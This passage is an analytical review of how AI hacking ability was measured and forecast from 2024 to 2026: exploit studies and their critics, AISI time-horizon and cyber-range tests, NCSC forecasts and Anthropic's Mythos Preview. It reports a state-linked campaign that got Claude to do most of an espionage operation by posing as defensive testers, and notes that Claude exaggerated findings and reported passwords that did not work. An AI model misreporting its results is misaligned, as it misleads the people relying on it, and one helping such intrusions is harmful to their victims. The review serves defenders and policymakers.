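| With description, average over single attempts | 40% | 0% |
| Without description, at least one success in five attempts | 7% (1 of 15 flaws) | Not tested |

The gap between 87% and 40% comes from repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed with a probability of $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The measured figure is a little lower because some flaws were harder than others. The higher figure matters to an attacker who can fail unnoticed, but the lower one matters more on a closely watched network, where each failure gives the defenders a chance to notice.

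An average attempt cost $3.52, so at a 40% success rate, each success cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues assumed that a human expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour, or $25. They described these figures as rough estimates. The AI figure also leaves out the time the researchers spent checking by hand whether each attack had succeeded.

Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw was harder for the model than exploiting it. They also suggested that the difference between GPT-4 and the other models might reflect an emergent ability. The all-or-nothing score makes this hard to judge, for reasons Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had given a year earlier. The weaker models seemed to fail mostly because they used the tools badly, and a finer measure might have shown gradual progress.

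### The case against the 87%

Within days, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He objected that 15 flaws were a tiny sample of the thousands reported each year. The team had also chosen flaws it could reproduce, which probably made the set easier than average. In February, Rohlf had published a similar reply, *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, to an earlier paper from the same group.

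Rohlf's main objection was that GPT-4 could have looked up the attacks through its web search. He found that other people had already published working attacks for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The official database linked to them. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the flaws they tested became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that it still exploited nine of those. This is a good reply to the suspicion that GPT-4 had memorised the attacks, but it doesn't rule out that the model found them by searching.

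Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, without web access, and it failed because the description omitted a necessary detail. He concluded that the researchers had built an "intelligent scanner and crawler" and had not shown that GPT-4 could devise an attack. His explanation also fits the fall to 7%, since a model that doesn't know which flaw it is looking for can't easily search for the matching attack.

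Nobody outside the group could settle the question, because Fang and colleagues had not published their prompts, code or the model's outputs. OpenAI had asked them not to make the prompts public, but they offered to share them on request. Rohlf argued that publication would have endangered no one and that secrecy mainly hurt defenders.

Other professionals were also unconvinced. A subscriber to Dailydave, a long-running security mailing list, recommended Rohlf's article as an "excellent piece" (Koshy, 2024). In an interview for IBM, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology saw language models as a "co-pilot for hacking" that still needed human instructions (Gregory, 2024). ITPro covered the Illinois results under the headline *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, which was nearly the opposite of their message.

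### Which objections lasted

The complaint about the sample was right. In March 2025 several of the same researchers published a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which collected 40 critical flaws in web applications. Each flaw took 5 to 24 hours of work to reproduce. Even with a description of the flaw and five attempts, the best AI system exploited only 13%. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the new flaws were all critical and the AI had to achieve one of eight specified kinds of damage. But the earlier result of 87% would have been far too high an estimate of the share of known flaws that AI could exploit.

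The objection about public attacks was a good one in 2024, but it mattered more for explaining the results than for judging the danger, because criminals can search the web too. If a model can take a published attack, adapt it to a particular system and run it cheaply, systems with unpatched flaws are at greater risk, whether or not the model has invented anything. Rohlf accepted that language models could automate such work, but he doubted that this changed the balance between attackers and defenders, and warned against confusing what AI can do with what only AI can do. His argument concerns marginal risk, and it is strongest if existing tools already do the same job at a similar price.

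His claim that there was little evidence of AI exploiting flaws by itself became outdated as models improved. In June 2024 the Illinois group reported that teams of AI agents could exploit some flaws without a description. Schneier reprinted the paper's abstract in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, calling it "interesting research". Better models brought a bigger change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a 90% success rate on 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench flaws, averaged over single attempts. The model had neither a description of the flaws nor the application's source code. Its predecessor scored 87%, the same as GPT-4 in 2024, but its task was much harder than GPT-4's.

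Those flaws had been public since mid-2024, so the new models could have learned about them in training. Anthropic later ran a test that was close to the experiment Rohlf had asked for, and its result is harder to explain that way. Researchers gave 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser to Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, and it built eight working attacks without human help.

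Rohlf also claimed that AI helped defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers. He gave no measurements for this claim, which is much stronger than anything he disproved. His criticism of the Illinois group for publishing conclusions without the data also applies to his own claim.

### The first unknown flaws, and DARPA's second contest

Attackers can exploit a known flaw only where nobody has repaired it, but defenders have no chance to repair a *zero-day vulnerability*, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report from the Washington think tank IAPS, an AI model first discovered one in 2024, in work by Google's Project Zero. The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers repaired it before it reached an official release.

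For most of 2025, people who reported security flaws found by AI counted them in single or double digits, though some of the flaws were serious. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2-Codex for Secure Coding* describes how a researcher using an OpenAI model to study a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, found several more. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 flaws, far more than a forecaster would have expected from the 2025 counts.

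DARPA held the final of a second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, at DEF CON in August 2025. There were again seven finalists, but this time their systems used language models alongside the older methods and worked on real open-source software, in which DARPA's staff had planted 70 flaws. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the previous year's semifinal. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won $4 million.

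The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence than the 77% because people who plant flaws may unintentionally choose ones that look like textbook examples. The organisers put the average cost of a task at about $152, cheap enough for ordinary software projects to consider.

Like the 2016 contest, this one scored teams on defence, and the finalists released their systems for anyone to use. But attackers can also use these systems, as they can fuzzers, and a system that has to prove a flaw is real does part of an attacker's work. The results therefore helped defenders mainly if they used the systems first.

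### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign run largely by AI. It had detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

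Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. They had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, which was an easy lie to tell because real testers make similar requests.

If AI does 80% of the work, the same staff could in principle handle five times as many targets, or ten times as many if it does 90%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check. The percentage is also a share of tasks that doesn't account for their difficulty, and the decisions left to people may have been the most important ones.

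Security researchers doubted Anthropic's announcement. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that other organisations need to look for the same attackers, and that the attackers had used ordinary tools which defenders could already detect. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get so much reliable work out of a model that often refused or misled everyone else. Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people in order to get open models regulated. Anthropic had also first reported that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and had to correct this to thousands in total, often several per second.

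The lack of technical evidence is the most serious of these complaints. Anthropic could read the conversations on its own service, so it was in a good position to estimate Claude's share of the work, but outsiders had to take the figure on trust. The announcement also advertised how capable Claude was. However, Anthropic disclosed the mistakes and the low success rate, which a company that only wanted to impress or frighten people would probably have left out.

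Anthropic's central claim was about how much of the work AI did, so the use of ordinary tools doesn't count against it. Automation can let an attacker reach more targets with the same tools. In early 2026, according to IAPS, a single attacker reportedly used AI to break into nine Mexican government organisations in under two months and took hundreds of millions of citizen records. That case makes the automation in Anthropic's account easier to believe, although it doesn't confirm the 80% to 90% figure.

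### The British government's forecasts

The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published forecasts before and after most of these events. The forecasts are easier to judge than most warnings because they have dates and use a standard probability scale. On that scale, "almost certain" means about 95% or more, and "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, predicted that over the next two years AI would help attackers mainly with researching their targets, writing deceptive messages and sorting through stolen data. Finding new flaws and moving through a network would still depend on human experts. The agency expected AI to help novices most with phishing, and not at all with moving through a network.

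In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) extended its forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It expected the most important development to be AI that helps people find and exploit security flaws. Sixteen months earlier, it had expected only limited gains in this area.

| Forecast | Stated likelihood | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Plausible, but nobody has a good count of attacks with and without AI |
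| January 2024: no advanced uses of AI in attacks before 2025 | Likely ("unlikely to be realised") | No public case before 2025 |
| May 2025: attackers exploit newly announced flaws faster by 2027 | Almost certain | Average delay fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026 |
| May 2025: no fully automated, advanced attack from start to finish by 2027 | Likely ("unlikely to 2027") | People still directed the campaign that Anthropic reported |

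The figures for the delay between a flaw's announcement and its first exploitation come from IAPS, and they make the fall look larger than it was. Attackers may not exploit a flaw announced in 2018 until years later, which raises the average delay for that year. A flaw announced in April 2026 could not yet have had a long delay when IAPS reported the figures. The NCSC was probably right about the direction of the change, but its speed is uncertain.

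The forecast about fully automated attacks has so far been literally correct. The agency wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", and in September 2025 they did. But a reader in May 2025 could easily have taken this to mean that people would still do most of the work, and by September, if Anthropic was right, they were doing only 10% to 20% of it.

The 2024 forecast about novices looks weaker. It predicted that AI would not help them move through a network, but the attacker in Mexico compromised hundreds of internal servers. That attacker may not have been a novice, though, and the forecast's two-year period had almost ended.

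Both documents warned of their own limits. The first assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" without defining one, so almost any large error could be blamed on a breakthrough. The second stated more directly that "Technical surprise is likely." In December 2026 the agency published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

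Overall, the agency predicted attackers' behaviour well but was rather slow to anticipate what the models could do. That is understandable, because its job is to watch attackers, and its classified sources would more readily show what attackers were doing than what the next model could do.

### Why many professionals discounted the warnings

Security companies had been selling products against AI attacks for years before such attacks were common. Aksela and colleagues cited a survey from late 2019 in which more than 80% of decision-makers were worried about AI attacks. Darktrace, a British company that sells AI-based defences, had commissioned the survey. When the NCSC published its first forecast, the journalist Muncaster (2024) wrote in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning* that companies with something to sell had made it hard to tell real threats from "scaremongering". By then,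 ignoring such claims since 2017 had done security professionals very little harm.

The tests were also artificial. Many used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. Real attackers don't know in advance that a way in exists, as contestants do, and have to avoid being caught while they look for one. Even in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that such puzzles test isolated skills along a prepared path. Its more realistic tests used a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, but it had no active defenders and less of the clutter that builds up on a network people use. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking because the company could no longer rule this out, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model was.

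These were sound reasons to doubt that a high score meant a successful attack, but weaker reasons to ignore the trend. A model that went from 13% to 90% on the same collection of flaws in 11 months had probably improved at something, even if the collection is a poor imitation of a company's network.

The professionals' most practical argument was that ordinary attacks already worked. Hankin told the Lords that the most prominent attacks of 2017, including WannaCry and NotPetya, had succeeded because people had not installed available patches. Kolochenko had said much the same about basic security in 2018. Criminals who can get in through an old flaw do not need AI, and a company with limited money should fix that flaw first. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed security patches at least once a month.

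This was good advice about defence but a poor reason to predict that AI would change little. As with spear phishing, cheaper attacks make more victims worth targeting. If breaking into a small firm through an old flaw earns a criminal $15 on average, the attack loses money with a human expert, who would cost $25 by the Illinois group's estimate, but makes a profit with GPT-4, at $8.80. When more flaws go unrepaired, criminals have more opportunities for such attacks.

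Some practitioners changed their minds when AI began to find flaws in software they knew. The evaluation company Irregular wrote in *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* that the profession had watched language models for three years with "curiosity and skepticism". Its testing system then started to find real flaws by accident, including three zero-days. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran security researcher, argued in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that finding flaws suits AI agents unusually well, because an attack either succeeds or fails and an agent can keep trying indefinitely.

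By November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, saw the sceptics' observation as a reason for alarm. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that he expected a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale.

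## The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of AI hacking ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, has tested how well AI models can hack since 2023. Demonstrations such as GPT-4's attacks on 15 known flaws don't show how quickly models are improving, so AISI gave the same set of tasks to one model after another and worked out a rate. In May 2026 it published its estimates, with a long list of reasons to be careful with them, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

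### From task lengths to a doubling time

AISI measures time horizons, a method best known from METR's work on software tasks. It has five steps.

1. *Collect tasks.* AISI uses a "narrow" suite of self-contained exercises in skills such as breaking into websites and working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The longest would take an expert 12 hours.
2. *Find out how long experts need.* AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks. For the others, experts estimated the time.
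3. *Let a model try every task.* AISI allows it 2.5 million tokens per task and records how often it succeeds.
4. *Find the length at which it becomes unreliable.* Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer. AISI looks for the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time, which is its 80% time horizon.
5. *Fit a curve across models.* AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. The curve has a constant doubling time.

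The fourth step takes some arithmetic, because no task sits at exactly 80%. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. A simple one is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert a time $t$, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls. Suppose $h$ is 64 minutes and $b$ is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of 16-minute tasks, 50% of 64-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take over four hours. Its 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon, so horizons from studies with different thresholds are not comparable. The doubling times are, as long as the steepness stays about the same from model to model.

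AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means it would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in the suite and the model has the same token limit. The 16 minutes measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, which could be two minutes or an hour.

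### Two estimates, then two models far above them

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by a factor of about 2.8 a year and the second by about 5.9. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April, and both were well above either trend.

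Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The slower trend, which doubles every eight months, predicts a horizon of $16 \times 2^{6.4/8}$, or about 28 minutes, by April 2026, about 6.4 months after Sonnet 4.5's release. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's, which is 4.9 doublings.

| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in April 2026 | 28 minutes | 41 minutes |
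| Horizon reaches eight hours | End of 2028 | August 2027 |

The suite's six longest tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit.

The example somewhat overstates the surprise, because a single model can fall above or below the fitted line, and AISI has since described Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking. But even if the line had been at 32 minutes in September 2025, twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the faster trend would have reached only about 82 minutes by April 2026.

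AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The models came from competing companies, which makes a fluke in one company's training a less likely explanation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI drew the same conclusion. However, two results from the same month can't establish a faster trend.

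The change from 8 months to 4.7 is also based on few models. When AISI left out any one of them, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for it. But this check can't detect a fault in the tasks, because every model faced the same ones. The February estimate was also internal, and by the time the public saw it in May, the two new models had overtaken it.

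### Where the method runs out

Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more. Solving five of them gives a model a success rate of 83%, and solving four gives it 67%, so one task can determine whether it reaches 80%. AISI also had only a few human timings for these six tasks.

Errors in the experts' estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the trend less than the horizon. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend is wrong only if the errors differ between short and long tasks. For example, if the estimates were too high mainly for long tasks, progress would look faster than it was.

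The token limit, by contrast, probably makes recent progress look slower than it is, because recent models gain the most from a larger budget. AISI kept the limit so that models would remain comparable, and because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon.

Even with the limit, the suite had become too easy. The method depends on finding where a model starts to fail, and Mythos Preview didn't fail on AISI's longest tasks. Its result is therefore a lower bound with a very wide margin of error above it, so the government can no longer rely on this measurement to anticipate what is coming.

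### The Lyptus Research study

Other researchers had applied the same method to hacking. In June 2025 Sean Peters estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes, doubling roughly every five months. He gave each model one attempt per task, relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks take people, and took all his longer tasks from capture-the-flag contests. A larger study from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, addressed some of these limitations. It used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

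| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI calculated the last figure from METR's results, leaving out Mythos Preview.

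Lyptus's long record makes a real acceleration more plausible. The time horizons it measured rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. But the studies are not fully independent. They use the same method and test many of the same models, so a fault in the method could affect each of them.

Lyptus also found that raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent rate of progress Lyptus estimated, an increase of that size would take about ten months, so a horizon quoted without its token budget leaves out important information.

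### Attacks on whole networks

Mahmoud Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) explains that AISI built cyber ranges because it largely shared many security professionals' doubts about short hacking puzzles.

One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

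A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI took these results as a sign that a model can improve notably between releases. It may be right, but with ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck.

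AISI worded the April result narrowly. According to The Decoder, it said that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had access to the network. AISI promised harder tests with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

### How far open-weight models lag

The companies behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can monitor how customers use their models and cut off a customer's access, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up. In mid-2026, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and compared them with older closed models.

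| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on short tasks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on short tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Progress on The Last Ones | As far as Opus 4.5 | Less far than Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on The Last Ones | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI put open models' lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer figure is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the simulated network, though AISI regarded its simulated-network tests as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it had so few of them. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months. It also found that the length of tasks models could manage doubled every 5.7 months, so open models could manage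 tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

Safeguards barely hindered the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. A run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, enough to run V4-Pro about 71 times. The extra attempts would help an attacker if the failures were due to chance, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

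If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. AISI did not make this forecast, and it warned that it could not tell from its results whether open models would repeat the jump of April 2026.

### The Zero Energy test

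AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and experts from the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a route for the attacker in earlier ranges but left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a weakness that the designers had missed.

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed.

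| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The medians come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These times measure how long the model worked, so they are not time horizons. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

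Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model has a high success rate against this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing so well. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

How the models got in impressed AISI more than their score did. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The Astra models could not simply have looked up published attacks, as Rohlf had complained GPT-4 might have done. They had no internet access, and no one had published an attack on the network, which AISI had just invented.

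Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of them:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. This leaves fewer ways in, but also less to search.
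- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but in effect they started as though an attacker already had a foothold.

The setup mistake matters for how OpenAI classifies its models. OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can either devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems. AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. They do, but an attack that begins with a foothold skips some of the first steps. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

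The lack of defenders may matter more, since Zero Energy did not test whether a model could evade detection. In September the evaluation company Irregular had compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own tests. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra, but the rate in evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's findings, since the two used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened."

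### What officials did with the numbers

Peters had argued that a time horizon is mainly useful for making progress understandable. An official who has never seen a hacking test can understand that a model completes a six-minute task half the time, and can then ask when it will complete a day-long one. AISI said it tracked the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and worked with bodies such as the NCSC, which advises businesses.

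But AISI was careful not to answer the official's question. It called its curve "an imperfect model" and said it was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It also said the evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular ability, or how well models would do against defended systems. Help Net Security nevertheless treated the curve as a projection, in a headline that described AI as "speeding past earlier projections".

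Other departments mostly kept AISI's caveats. In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited AISI's evaluations as evidence of very quick improvement. But DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) also acknowledged that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding, and described work on using the models in the government's own cyber defence. This was a sensible response because it sought evidence that AISI's tests could not provide.

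That month the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). AISI had used almost the same words in May about how fast the horizon was doubling. The agencies may have reached their view independently, and their claim differs from AISI's because models can improve without attackers using them. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since the warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

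AISI's tone had grown firmer by December. It called the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", and said it had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because a test that models pass on their first try can't reveal a slowdown, and AISI could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, admitted that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

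The NCSC published its response on the same day as the result. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, it told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised its practical advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. The advice was not new, but the agency wanted organisations to follow it much faster.

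## Claude Mythos Preview and the response of governments

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public, because the model was so good at breaking into software. Instead, Anthropic gave it only to about 50 selected organisations, an approach called *restricted release*, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as capable. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it had no clear idea what the public should do with the extra time. Anthropic knew that companies could use the time to fix flaws in their own software.

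### The leak and the private warnings

The public learned about the model by accident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in an online data store that anyone could search. The company blamed human error in setting up its publishing system.

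The draft, which became public on 26 March, described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It predicted a wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and proposed giving defenders a head start. It also said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, so Anthropic had both a practical and a safety reason to restrict it.

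Anthropic also privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare*. The prediction is specific about the year, but it gives no probability and doesn't define "large-scale", so a single year of attacks could hardly refute it.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the defensive programme. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

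It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three finds in the announcement:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem
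- several flaws in Linux that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

The developers had already repaired all three flaws, so other experts could examine them. For many of the rest, Anthropic published only a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but anyone who later receives the description can compute its hash and check whether the two match.

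A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash and has not changed it since, but not that the flaw is serious or even real. The public list of hashes gives a date for each finding, but that date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's publication.

In April, outsiders could not confirm the "thousands" of flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, searched the public catalogue that month and found 40 records crediting Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing. The low count was weak evidence against Anthropic, because the industry's convention is to wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw so that the software's developers can fix it. The senators who heard Dario Amodei's warning about biological weapons in 2023 also had to take the main evidence on trust, but in this case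 Anthropic could eventually publish the details of a flaw, once somebody had fixed it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. It also reported that Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, had fixed 271 flaws it found while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

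The report also compared the model's findings with reviewers' assessments. In more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real, but rated only 1,094 (62%) high or critical. If the same proportion held for the unexamined flaws, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical, though Anthropic did not say that the examined flaws had been chosen at random.

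### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

The restriction made sense only if Mythos Preview could do something that attackers couldn't already do with other models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. Fort works for AISLE, a company whose own AI system finds and fixes flaws. He gave open-weight and other inexpensive models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one completely worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

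But Fort had already isolated the faulty code and explained its context. A model that called every piece of code faulty would have passed the FreeBSD test. After a reader pointed this out, Fort also gave six models the repaired code, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. He acknowledged that his tests did not show that these models could find such flaws unaided in a whole program, or turn them into working attacks.

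*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a security tester, describes a harder version of the test. The company Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the whole files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None of the models found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right part of the file.

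Fort gave a good reply to part of this in the discussion below the essay. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had received the results of a Mythos Preview scan in May. The scan listed five flaws as confirmed, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. AISLE then examined the repaired code and found six more. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, since AISLE's system chooses where to look and checks what it finds. The curl result supports him, but curl is a single program that many people and AI tools had already examined.

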